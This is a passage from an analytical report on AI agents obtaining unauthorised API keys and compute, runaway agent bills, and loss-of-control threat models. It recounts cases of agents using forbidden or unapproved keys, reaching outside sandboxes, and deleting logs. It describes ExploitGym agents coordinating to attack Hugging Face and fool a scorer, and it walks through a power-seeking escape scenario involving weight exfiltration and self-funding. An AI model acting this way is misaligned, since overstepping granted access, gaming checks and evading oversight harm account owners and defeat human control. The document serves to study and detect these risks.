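| Work done where the operator doesn't look | A way to send requests outside the harness's records | Someone checking the provider's usage records and acting on them |
| Work that continues after someone stops the agent | A program that keeps making requests, on a machine that stays on | Revoking the key or stopping the machine |
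| A population of instances that funds itself | Income, machines, accounts with providers, and new keys when old ones fail | Several companies acting together, if they can identify the accounts |

One possible harm is a large bill. At the prices given earlier, a tree of 364 instances cost from $11 to about $2,000, depending on the model. That could be painful for an individual, and it could use up credit that other applications on the account need. But the loss is financial, and the owner can stop it.

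When an agent's script calls a model, the harness doesn't record the requests, so the harm depends on what the script is using the model for. An agent might also call its own model through an interface that people watch less closely than the one it normally runs in. This work is hidden from the operator, but the provider still processes every request.

A developer who closes a session may reasonably believe the agent has stopped. But if a script is still calling the model and running the commands it returns, an agent is still working unsupervised.

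METR calls the general case a *rogue deployment*, which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The definition doesn't mention motive, size or survival. A few agents that a forgotten script keeps running could therefore qualify, even if they are only finishing yesterday's work. Subagents that the user can see wouldn't qualify, even if they run up a large bill. Neither would a script that sends single captioning requests, because those requests aren't agents.

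METR distinguishes between starting a rogue deployment and making it robust, and it judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly do only the first. A deployment that depends on one revocable key is very fragile.

**A self-funding population** is the only one of the four that could put agents beyond human control for long. The agents would have to earn at least as much as their inference and machines cost, and replace whatever the companies shut off. Bollinger and colleagues point out a possible feedback loop, in which more compute makes an agent more capable and so able to obtain still more.

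Even so, a self-funding population would be catastrophic only if it also did something terrible or disrupted systems that very many people rely on, such as the cloud services, energy grids and financial systems that Bollinger and colleagues mention. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. By these definitions, a bill, some unwatched work or a leftover script would normally be a local harm.

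### The power-seeking scenario, step by step

Bollinger and colleagues investigated whether people outside the AI companies could detect a loss of control from open sources. They interviewed 14 experts and developed two threat models, the first of which is a power-seeking agent that escapes its developer and accumulates resources.

In one hypothetical scenario, an agent works inside a major AI lab. After a routine change to its reward function, it begins optimising for self-preservation, and it recognises that an upcoming evaluation may lead to it being modified or shut down. Over several weeks, it uses compromised API credentials to obtain more compute and copy its weights to outside machines. By the time researchers notice and try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. The agent then buys more compute with cryptocurrency it earned by submitting automated reports to bug bounty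 programmes, which pay for the discovery of software flaws.

An agent with nothing but a model key would not get far through this:

| Step | What a model key supplies | What else the step takes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising for self-preservation | Nothing | A lasting aim, and awareness of the coming evaluation |
| Obtaining more compute inside the lab | More model calls, at the account holder's expense | Access to the lab's own system for allocating compute |
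| Copying the weights out | Nothing | The weights, and credentials for wherever they are stored and sent |
| Running copies outside | Calls to the provider's copy, until someone revokes the key | The weights, and hardware that can run them |
| Paying for further compute | A way to spend the account holder's money | The agent's own income |

The scenario's "API credentials" help move weights out of a lab, so they must give access to storage or cloud accounts. They are easy to confuse with model keys, which don't give that access.

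Bollinger and colleagues also describe a variant that needs no stolen weights. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a model reason for longer, which is known as inference-time scaling. An agent that relied on this would need continued access to inference from one or more commercial providers, which the paper says is available pseudonymously. It would then get its compute through keys both inside and outside the lab. It would also need money, somewhere to run its harness, and a reason to keep operating.

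This variant is easier to begin but leaves the agent more exposed, because every reasoning step passes through a provider and few providers serve frontier models. The paper calls this "inference chokepoint" the most reliable current structural point for detection, and suggests looking for unusual patterns of API calls and unexpected inference costs. That seems right for frontier models, as long as the provider can tell the agent's traffic from a customer's. An agent could avoid the chokepoint by running a model with freely downloadable weights, but it would need suitable hardware and might have to use a weaker model.

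In June 2026, the authors wrote that current systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities this threat model requires, though the gap was narrowing quickly. They recommended putting more of the near-term effort into their second threat model, in which an institution gives an agent legitimate access and the agent goes beyond what the institution intended. Their example is a military logistics system that gradually reroutes supplies according to its own assessments.

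In the second model, which is closer to the ordinary problem with keys, the agent doesn't need to steal anything because somebody gave it access that was too broad. Connection records are less useful here because every connection looks authorised, so someone has to compare what the agent did with what they wanted it to do.

### How risk scales classify resource acquisition

Published frameworks for loss of control treat unauthorised resource acquisition either as a warning sign or as an event to grade by its consequences. IST treats it as a warning sign, listing it as an indicator alongside deception, scheming and self-preserving behaviour. The IST scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms of control.

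IST placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, which requires that behaviour move from a test environment into a production one and that several pieces of evidence point to the same indicator. The indicator in these cases was unauthorised resource acquisition, a term IST uses broadly enough to include an agent reaching the open internet from a sandbox. A script that spends $5 through a key meant for another application would presumably count too, so the indicator alone is a poor measure of how serious an event is.

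Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, grades events by their consequences. In Bollinger and colleagues' summary, a "deviation" causes harm short of national-level consequences, a "bounded" loss of control is severe and difficult but not impossible to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent and as severe as possible. Unauthorised spending on a key would be at most a deviation. A self-funding population of agents could be a bounded loss of control if it did severe damage.

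Grey and Segerie list autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself and keeps them running, as a dangerous capability separate from power-seeking. The two should be kept separate because an agent can acquire resources without replicating, as when it uses a stray key to finish a task. It can also start many instances with full permission, as happens every day with subagents. Merging the categories would mean overlooking the stray key or flagging ordinary delegation.

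The International AI Safety Report, which Bollinger and colleagues quote, uses "loss of control" only for systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent running on someone else's key normally doesn't meet this definition, because the owner or the provider can revoke the key.

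## Do agents use keys and compute that nobody gave them?

They sometimes do, both in tests and in ordinary work. There are few published cases from ordinary work, and most come from people who found an unexpected bill, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. In all the cases below, the agent seems to have used the extra compute for the task it was already doing.

### The Codex session that used an application's key

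In mid-July 2026, a developer split a large batch of image and video analysis among ten Codex sessions, all running GPT-5.6 Sol on a ChatGPT subscription. Each session's brief told it to keep working until its share was complete. The brief also prohibited certain actions, such as using the ChatGPT website, but didn't mention the metered API. The developer explains in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* that they hadn't planned to use the API, so they never thought to forbid it.

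One of the sessions wrote Python scripts that sent the images and videos to OpenAI's API, using a key from an application's `.env` file. The developer first said the key was in the agent's working folder, but later corrected this. The file was at the top of the repository, and the session was running in its own folder a few levels down.

The agent's scripts look carefully engineered. The agent checked that the machine could reach OpenAI's servers and started with a pilot of six items. While it waited for the responses, it wrote a script to audit the results and a 612-line script for the videos that would not run until all 1,367 results from another stage were in. The first draft could already use either OpenAI or Google's Gemini, whose key was in the same file, and both companies billed the developer. Because a live application also used the Gemini key, the developer can't tell how much of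 the Gemini bill came from the agent.

OpenAI's billing export shows 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens, all on 19 July and all through one key. The usage dashboard puts the cost at about $453. The model on the bill is GPT-5.5. At $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, which is what its successor GPT-5.6 Sol cost at launch, the usage comes to:

- 56.3 million input tokens: $281.50
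- 5.9 million output tokens: $177.00
- Total: $458.50

That is about 1% more than the dashboard figure, and a small discount for cached input would explain the difference. If GPT-5.5 had similar prices, the charge was ordinary metered usage, not a billing error. The average request used roughly 29,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens and cost about 24 cents, so no single request would have looked alarming. The account had a $600 spending limit, but three automatic recharges helped push the month's bill past it.

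The order of events is less certain. The developer says the session reached its subscription limit and then wrote the scripts instead of stopping. But the line numbers the developer cites from the saved transcript suggest the opposite order. Part of the first script is at the very start, the session is waiting for API responses at around line 1,100, and the limit message comes at the end, after line 4,400. This order is also more plausible, because a session that has used up its subscription can't call the model, which it needs to write a script.

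There may be an innocent explanation. The transcript seems to begin partway through a script, so an earlier limit message could be missing, and someone could have resumed the session after that message. But if the line numbers reflect the real order, the agent began using the API while it still had allowance. It may have treated the job as batch processing, which is usually done with a script that calls an API, and used the same key as the repository's application.

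This makes the case weaker evidence than it first appeared that an agent will look for another key when it reaches a spending limit. It is still good evidence that a coding agent can use someone's key for an unapproved purpose with its ordinary permissions and without anyone attacking it. The scripts sent individual requests to an older model than the one the session was running on, and did not start more copies of the agent. The unusual charges lasted one day.

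The developer treats the other nine sessions as irrelevant, but they would have been a natural comparison. If they had similar briefs and could reach the same file, it would be useful to know whether they used the key.

### A key that the prompt had forbidden

Improvado, which sells marketing-data software, has published a first-hand account of a more expensive overnight incident. Its staff were using a benchmark of customer-service tasks to test whether a new way of retrieving information helped agents. They intended the runs to use only a subscription the company already paid for, and the system prompt included an instruction not to use a particular API key.

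An agent that got stuck overnight rewrote its simulation engine to call the same models through a key it was forbidden to use, which was in a local environment file. That night's calls cost $1,768. Over five benchmark runs, the charges came to $4,167, or 94% of the month's spending on the key.

This case is more troubling than the Codex one because there was a rule and the agent broke it. Improvado calls the agent "capable and obedient", which seems too favorable. It argues that an instruction in a prompt competes with the goal and everything else the model has to process, so the agent may not follow it when blocked. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the agent lost track of the instruction or noticed it and went ahead anyway. A transcript might show which happened, but Improvado doesn't quote one, name the model or say what the obstacle was.

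Improvado also had to partly reconstruct the totals. It had 161 scripts using the same key, and it describes tracing the spending as "indirect detective work across logs and calendars". The agent also may not have broken the rule five times, because once it had rewritten the engine, later runs could have kept using the key without any new decision. However, daily spending on the key fell from about $278 to under $2 when Improvado removed the key from the file, which fits the company's account.

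Improvado has a commercial interest in the story. In its article, the company invites readers to talk to it about agents with enforced spending limits, and an incident in which a written instruction fails is good advertising for such agents. This is mostly a reason to be careful with the article's general conclusions rather than to doubt the incident, because a company has less to gain from inventing an embarrassing mistake of its own.

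In another report, a program may have used someone's keys without a model deciding to. *Rifling the drawers* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a user who spent a day testing a program called prime-agent and found that it had discovered their OpenAI and OpenRouter keys. (OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account.) The program used these keys instead of the user's subscriptions, and the user couldn't find a proper way to turn off the providers it had detected.

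The complaint about "auto-detected providers" suggests that the harness searches for keys by design. Claude Code's documented preference for an API key over a subscription login can have a similar effect. Sloan groups prime-agent with agents that modify themselves, so the harness and the model may be harder to distinguish here than usual. The complaint does show that a user can end up paying metered rates without any model trying to get more money, but a single quote with no logs and no amount can't show that a model chose to switch.

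### An empty account and a weakened sandbox

Tests show more clearly what the agent knew and had been told. In the METR episode described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-3.5 with a free model after finding that its account had run out of credit. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that the instructions called for GPT-3.5.

The order of events is clear here, so this episode is better evidence than the Codex case of a link between running out of credit and looking for other compute. But the agent used a service that a stranger was offering for free. It disobeyed an instruction about which model to use, and in real work it might have sent private data to that stranger, but it didn't spend anyone's money. The episode doesn't show whether the agent would have used a paid key if one had been available.

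Anthropic has tested a related behaviour on a much larger scale. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with a resource outside that would help them finish. The test has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The resource can be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task descriptions may add urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use the resource.

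The results have improved a great deal between models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, is the source for the rates at which models used outside credentials or files: 39% of scenarios for Claude Mythos 5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's later results, as 杨 reports them, separate two other measures:

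- **Reaching outside, or trying to:** 21% to 32% of scenarios for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2.
- **Using something from outside without reasonable authorisation:** 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6% to 1.6% for the 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2.

The earlier rates probably include all use, justified or not. That would explain why they are higher than the rates for unauthorised use and, for the newer models, far below the rates for reaching outside.

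For a model key, reaching outside is roughly like opening another application's `.env` file, and using what is there is like sending a request that the application's owner pays for. The newer models still reach outside fairly often, but they seldom use what they find.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because the scenarios are designed to be tempting and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's products have. Anthropic warns against reading the rates as real-world probabilities. The test also covers more than spending, and a model might treat reading a file that helps with a task differently from running up a bill.

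Awareness of being tested could bias the results in the other direction, because a model that suspects a test might leave alone a credential it would otherwise have used. In Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model classified 43% of transcripts as cases where Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

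However, test awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The corresponding figures were almost the same for Mythos 5.1 (35%) and Opus 5.5 (36%), but Mythos 5.1 used outside resources without authorisation in 12.7% of scenarios, against at most 1.6% for Opus 5.5. The comparison is rough because the audits and the sandbox test use different scenarios, but something else seems to have changed between these models. Anthropic's researchers suspect that training on examples and environments with clear boundaries helped, though they haven't fully worked out the cause.

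There is also some evidence from actual use. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and that they were aimed at finishing the user's task. The figure isn't specific to keys, and it is a rate per completion, while an agent can easily produce hundreds of completions in one session. If each session had 200 completions and every incident fell in a different session, a rate of 0.01% would mean an incident in about 2% of sessions. The share would be lower if incidents cluster, as they probably do.

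### When agents pool their budgets

An agent can also get more compute from other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

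The agent that started the main message board was running short of compute and, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, handed its accumulated work to a new successor with more resources. According to the reconstruction in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the successor had the same task and received a dossier of the research so far. It became a central organiser and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

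The successor also assigned other agents as recruiters. They looked for agents with little compute budget left and persuaded them to use it on experiments that would inform the group but might make those agents fail their own tasks.

The cap on each agent didn't limit the total work on a task, because an agent's notes remained after its budget ran out and a successor could continue from them. Suppose every agent may use 10 million tokens and a successor needs 100,000 to read its predecessor's notes. Ten agents working in succession could then put about 99 million tokens of new work into a task that was supposed to get 10 million, using only about 1% of their combined tokens to read notes.

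OpenAI had launched all of the agents, and they redirected compute budgets that OpenAI had set aside for separate tasks. They didn't buy this compute or start their own successors. They also used some resources that belonged to other people, including Hugging Face credentials and a cloud sandbox that a customer of the computing company Modal had rented, but most of the reasoning ran on compute that OpenAI supplied.

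That dependence limited what the agents could do. A large share of the runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. Activity on the main board had fallen significantly by the end of the next day, though OpenAI has said that the compromise of its own systems continued after that. The message board's founder could hand over its work only because OpenAI happened to launch a suitable successor. An agent with a readable model key could start a successor itself, for as long as the account's bills were paid.

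The numbers here are estimates, because Wijk and colleagues had only six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But the handover itself is well supported, because the investigators had both the messages and the agents' reasoning.

### Persistence, a missing rule or resource acquisition?

There are at least three ways to read these cases. The agents may have been persistent in the ordinary way, trying another route when one was blocked. They may have lacked a rule about spending that they would have followed. Or they may be showing an early tendency to gather resources. The cases differ in ways that help to separate these readings:

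| Case | What the agent had been told | Was it stuck? | Whose resources it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex session | To finish the batch, with no rule about the API | Unclear | The developer's |
| Improvado | Not to use the key | Yes | Improvado's |
| prime-agent | No rule reported | No sign of it | The user's |
| Opus 4.6 | To use GPT-3.5 through a particular account | Yes, the account was empty | Those of whoever offered the free model |
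| Anthropic's sandbox test | To do a routine task, with no permission to go outside | It varied, but the outside item would help | None, since the test was a simulation |
| ExploitGym agents | To solve the task by exploiting a given flaw | Often, because many tasks were impossible | OpenAI's, Hugging Face's and a Modal customer's |

**Ordinary persistence** explains most of the cases in the table. Improvado's agent, Opus 4.6 and many of the ExploitGym agents were all stuck before they turned to something they weren't supposed to use. Agents also seem to do this more often when tasks are harder. 80,000 Hours quotes METR's finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough.

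Developers want much of this persistence. In the forum discussion of the Codex case, one user found it very useful that Codex switches between ways of connecting to GitHub when one fails. The developer agreed, but pointed out that none of those switches costs money. Another user's model replaced Google's map images with a provincial dataset, without being asked, because Google's terms don't allow machine learning. It made the change to comply with a restriction and gained no extra resources.

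If the Codex transcript is in chronological order, the agent began using the API before it was blocked, so persistence explains that case less well. The agent may instead have chosen a convenient tool and given no weight to who would pay.

**A missing rule** fits the Codex case best. The developer now tells agents not to use metered APIs or paid external calls, and to record their state and stop when they reach a limit. The developer believes these rules would have prevented the incident. Anthropic's sandbox test gives some evidence that clear rules help. 杨 reports that models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. For the 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, the rate fell to about 2% or lower.

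But a missing rule can't fully explain some cases. Improvado's agent had a rule and broke it. Opus 4.6 recognised that its instructions called for another model. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote that exploiting external infrastructure was "outside intended scope", then argued for continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

The wording of the rule might account for part of the difference. Anthropic's prompt let the model stop and report when it was blocked. Improvado's instruction, as the company describes it, only ruled out one key. An agent may be more likely to break a prohibition when it is blocked from its goal and has no approved way to give up. This is a guess from two cases that probably involved different models, but it would be easy to test.

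Even with a good rule, a 2% rate means that a company running 1,000 similarly tempting sessions should expect about 20 in which the agent reaches outside what it was given. Written rules also have to anticipate the ways an agent could spend money. The Codex developer's list of prohibitions didn't include the route the agent used.

**Early resource acquisition** is a literally accurate description, because most of these agents obtained compute or credentials that nobody had given them for the task. The more worrying version is that they have a lasting tendency to gather resources, in which case an agent might store up access for later.

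In the Codex case, the closest the agent came to this was adding a second provider. It built in access to Gemini from the first draft, so it had a spare source of compute before it needed one. But programmers routinely add such fallbacks, and the rest of the script was restrained. By default, it sent one request at a time and tried each item at most three times. An agent trying to get as much compute as it could would have had little reason to choose those defaults.

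Improvado's five runs show repeated use of a forbidden key, but only for the benchmark the company was running. The ExploitGym agents are the strongest evidence of power-seeking because of their scale and organisation, and because they used outsiders' computers and credentials. Yet they were trying to get a passing score, and some gave up their own chance of one to help the others, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would have tried to keep its computing power. This doesn't rule out power-seeking by the group as a whole, since a group can accumulate resources even if its members sacrifice themselves. But the organisers also used what they collected to try to fool the scorer.

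Persistence therefore seems to best explain most of these cases, and unclear rules make it worse. But even an agent that stops when its batch is done can spend a lot if the batch is large, and the key's owner pays regardless of the agent's motive.

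## What has happened when agents overspent on keys they were allowed to use?

Agents have run up bills from a few hundred dollars to an estimated $78,000 with keys that people gave them for the job. These are cases of wasteful spending, unlike the Codex session that used an application's key. The evidence tends to be weaker for larger sums, and the best-documented overruns cost less than $10,000.

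| Case | Trigger | What multiplied the cost | Time to discovery | Bill, and who paid | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the DN42 network, May 2026 | An order to scan the network by a deadline | Oversized machines and repeated deployment | About a day | $6,531, which AWS cut to $1,894; the operator | Good: a witness's own post, with chat logs |
| Ledger agent | A corrupted null value | Repeated attempts to fix it | Apparently under an hour | About $50,000; presumably the company | Fair: an institutional report on an unnamed company |
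| Codex child tasks, July 2026 | A request to check an interface | 826 child tasks | Not reported | An estimated $78,000; unclear whether anyone paid | Weak: a news article with no invoice |
| The $47,000 story | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | $47,000; unclear | Very weak: the versions conflict |

### A network scan on oversized machines

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the routing methods that internet providers use. In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning DN42 for open ports. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent chose five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and on-demand functions, to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". Members of the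 network estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough.

The five machines cost about $260 a day, only 4% of the $6,531.30 bill, based on the US price of a little over $2 an hour for this type (m8g.12xlarge). InfoQ reports that the agent also kept reapplying its deployment template, the file that lists the resources AWS should create, and so duplicated the whole set. About 25 copies of the five machines, running for a full day, would reach the total.

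Outgoing traffic could also account for a large share of the bill. AWS charges about nine cents per gigabyte at low volumes, so sending data at 20 Gbps costs roughly $800 an hour, and eight or nine hours at that speed would equal the whole bill. Only an itemised invoice would show how much each part contributed.

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is the first-hand account. It begins on 9 May, when the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. The agent said its AWS key would expire the following week, which might have encouraged it to choose fast machines. The post has sections on "gaslighting" the agent, wasting its outgoing traffic and trying to trap it with tarpits, which feed automated visitors endless junk. People provoking the agent may therefore have caused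 some of the cost.

Lan Tian is a good source for what the agent did on the network. The size of the bill presumably comes from what the operator told the network's members, although a figure exact to the cent is more believable than a round one.

The operator found out about the overspending when AWS charged their card, and AWS later waived $4,637 of the bill. Because the charge came from AWS rather than a model provider, a strict limit on the agent's model key would probably not have prevented the loss.

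InfoQ discusses the case alongside that of a three-person agency that was charged $14,000 for one day's use of Claude models through AWS. The agency also learned of the problem from the charge, but the cause was attackers who had stolen its keys rather than an agent overspending.

### The ledger agent

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a financial-services company that gave an agent read and write access to its billing databases to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. One record contained a corrupted null value that the agent's formatting tool couldn't process, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour, without anyone attacking it, the agent made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

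This account is third-hand. Churchill relies on a Help Net Security article about a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Mandiant's business is investigating incidents, which makes the case more credible than an anonymous post. But the company is unnamed, so outsiders can't question it, and both Google Cloud and Mandiant sell protection against this kind of failure.

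The numbers are also hard to reconcile with a simple loop, in which an agent waits for each answer before making its next call. They work out to $3.33 per call and more than four calls a second. At $5 per million input tokens, $3.33 buys about 670,000 tokens, and no large model processes that many in a quarter of a second.

Either many calls ran at once, or much of the money went to something other than model output, such as expensive database queries. Churchill's phrase "cloud charges" would cover both. The case is decent evidence that one bad record can start a very expensive loop, but weak evidence of what a loop of model calls costs.

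Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem, because there was no adversary. That seems too pessimistic, since the company could have tested the agent on a copy of the ledger with some damaged records.

### 826 child tasks and a token counter

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a Codex session from 10 July 2026. A user asked Codex to check the interface of one product module, using GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning. Codex created 826 child tasks and switched to GPT-5.6 Sol at its Ultra setting. The work spread to back-end infrastructure, login systems, audits and release preparation. The user didn't have to confirm any of this.

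Cross says the disclosure came on 26 September, but doesn't name the user or say where it appeared. The $78,000 is an estimate, and Cross quotes no invoice. The only token count in the article is 147.9 billion "local token counters" for a group of 104 child tasks. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives Sol's launch price for cached input as $0.50 per million tokens, a tenth of the $5 for fresh input. At those prices, the count would come to:

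- $739,500 if every token were fresh input
- $73,950 if every token were cached input

The second figure is close enough to $78,000 to suggest that whoever made the estimate treated nearly all of the tokens as cached.

That would be a reasonable assumption, because most of what a local counter counts is the same conversation, resent by the harness. *measuring tokens*, a guide to reading agent logs, includes these repeats in its broadest total because that is the local quantity closest to what a provider would bill. But the provider charges much less for cached repeats.

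baarse, in *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor*, gives the breakdown for a single Codex session. It had 3.30 billion input tokens, of which 98.7% came from the cache, and only 4.3 million output tokens. At Sol's launch prices, the session would have cost about $1,970, against $16,650 if all of the input had been fresh. The same mix of tokens would put the 147.9 billion at about $88,000.

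So $78,000 is a plausible price for that much text, if the count is right. There are some reasons to doubt the count:

- It implies an average of 1.4 billion tokens per child task. rulestack, in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, reports a 23-hour run in which 22 long-lived agents used 2.34 billion tokens between them. That is about 106 million each, or a thirteenth as much.
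- It is easy to inflate a count by adding up running totals. If a log records the total so far after every call, then adding the entries for n calls of equal size gives (n + 1)/2 times the true figure. For 1,000 calls, the result is about 500 times too high.
- It leaves out the other 722 child tasks. If they used as much on average as the 104, the whole run would have cost about $590,000 even at the cached price.

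Other users have misread counts like this. In an OpenAI forum thread titled *GPT-5.6*, one user found 9.31 billion tokens of context traffic in their logs, called them "billed tokens", and then said that description was wrong.

The state of the logs makes the Codex case hard to check. Cross reports that the agent deleted most of them, and that about 2,550 threads survive as metadata without the raw records. But the raw records would have been the best evidence of what deleted them. The user was running an early test version of the Codex program, so a bug is also possible. (Cross's summary describes the model as the alpha version, but the version number in the article belongs to the program.)

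One prompt could plausibly have led to hundreds of child tasks, since the two overnight runs described earlier had more than 350 each. The $78,000 loss is much less certain. OpenAI's billing export would show the actual amount, as it did for the July session that used an application's key.

### The $47,000 story

People who write about the cost of agents often repeat a story about a $47,000 bill. Two agents ran it up in some versions, and four agents or 23 subagents did in others.

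The versions with two agents and four agents could describe the same incident, if two agents in a group of four kept answering each other. The version with 23 subagents is harder to reconcile with the others because it describes one agent delegating too widely. Perhaps there were two incidents with the same cost, but it seems more likely that somebody attached a memorable figure to a different story.

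The difference affects which limit would help. A limit on turns would stop two agents from answering each other forever, but it would do little about 23 subagents that each take a reasonable number of turns. Developers would need a cap on delegation for that.

Ten retellings of one post are only one piece of evidence, though a reader who sees the story in ten places may think it is well established. A firsthand account with an invoice and the dates of the run would be stronger evidence than all of them. The DN42 case has most of this, and its retellings agree on the number of machines and the size of the bill because their writers could go back to Lan Tian's post. The $47,000 figure shouldn't be used to estimate what runaway agents cost until someone produces a similar account of it.

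### Agents under observation

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a small group of OpenClaw agents around the clock for two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine with storage, email, a chat account and unrestricted use of the command line. Of the agents they name, four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

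Two of the study's eleven case studies are about resources. One covers agents that wasted them by looping, and the other covers denial of service, in which something uses up a resource until legitimate work can't continue. Unlike in the cases above, the researchers know which models were running, what permissions they had and who told them to do what. They also published the full chat logs, so readers can check the account.

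The study shows that these failures can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because the participants were looking for weaknesses and some deliberately tried to exhaust the agents' resources. Shapira and colleagues point out that a single concrete example is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability.

The study also contains some evidence that agents don't naturally keep running without limit. OpenClaw agents can act without a new message from a person through scheduled jobs and a check-in that runs every 30 minutes by default. An agent could use either to keep working on a goal indefinitely, but the agents very rarely did so. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions instead, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously.

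Part of the reason may be that both scheduling mechanisms were unreliable during the study. But even after fixing the setup, the researchers didn't see agents use them without explicit instructions. This was in February 2026, and agents have since become more independent in at least one relevant way, since Codex at its Ultra setting now delegates without being asked.

### OpenClaw's intended $1.3 million

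The largest bill with reasonable evidence behind it came from intentional use. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, posted a screenshot of a usage dashboard showing $1,305,088.81 of OpenAI spending in 30 days, which OpenAI pays for. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that a team of three ran about 100 Codex instances, which made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens. The instances reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security flaws and removed duplicate bug reports.

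The OpenClaw project had a lot of this work to do. It had passed 302,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*.

Measured by volume, this looks much like a runaway:

| | Ledger agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per hour | More than 15,000 | About 10,600 on average |
| Duration | Under an hour | 30 days |
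| Cost per call | About $3.33 | About $0.17 |
| Total | About $50,000 | $1,305,089 |
| Did anyone want the work? | No | Yes |

An alarm set at 10,000 calls an hour would have gone off for both. A daily spending threshold has the same problem. Cross reports that the heaviest-spending tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at API prices, more than the whole DN42 bill. Any fixed threshold would also soon be out of date. Emberson found that the researchers' usage, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

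Even intended spending can be wasteful. Three people's maintenance work may not have been worth $1.3 million, although serving the requests presumably cost OpenAI less than it charges customers.

The dashboard also shows that the estimate for the 826 child tasks is rough. OpenClaw's average price was $2.16 per million tokens, several times the rate implied by the $78,000 figure. At $2.16 per million, the 147.9 billion tokens would have cost about $320,000.

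A lack of results is probably a better warning sign than a high number of calls. The user in the *GPT-5.6* thread counted 25,000 calls that produced no images. An operator who compares calls with finished work could notice this early, whatever the normal level of spending. This is harder for research or debugging, where an agent may do a lot of useful work before it has anything to show.

### What multiplies the cost

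The cost of a run is roughly:

```
cost = (instances × calls per instance × cost per call)
     + (machines × hours × hourly price)
```

The causes that recur in these cases each raise different terms:

| Cause | Term that grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | Calls per instance, and often cost per call | Ledger agent |
| Agents answering each other | Calls per instance | Some versions of the $47,000 story |
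| Recursive spawning | Instances | 826 child tasks |
| Checking while waiting | Calls per instance | Codex's goal mode |
| Oversized machines | Hourly price | DN42 |
| Repeated deployment | Machines | DN42 |

**Retry loops** are the most common cause of overruns in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), which has the best catalogue of them. The catalogue contains 110 reports from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns, and most of the rest are feature requests or admissions by maintainers that a spending control is missing. Retry loops account for 27 of the 110 reports. Another 22 are about costs that users couldn't see properly, 13 are about growing context, and 11 are about delegation to too many agents.

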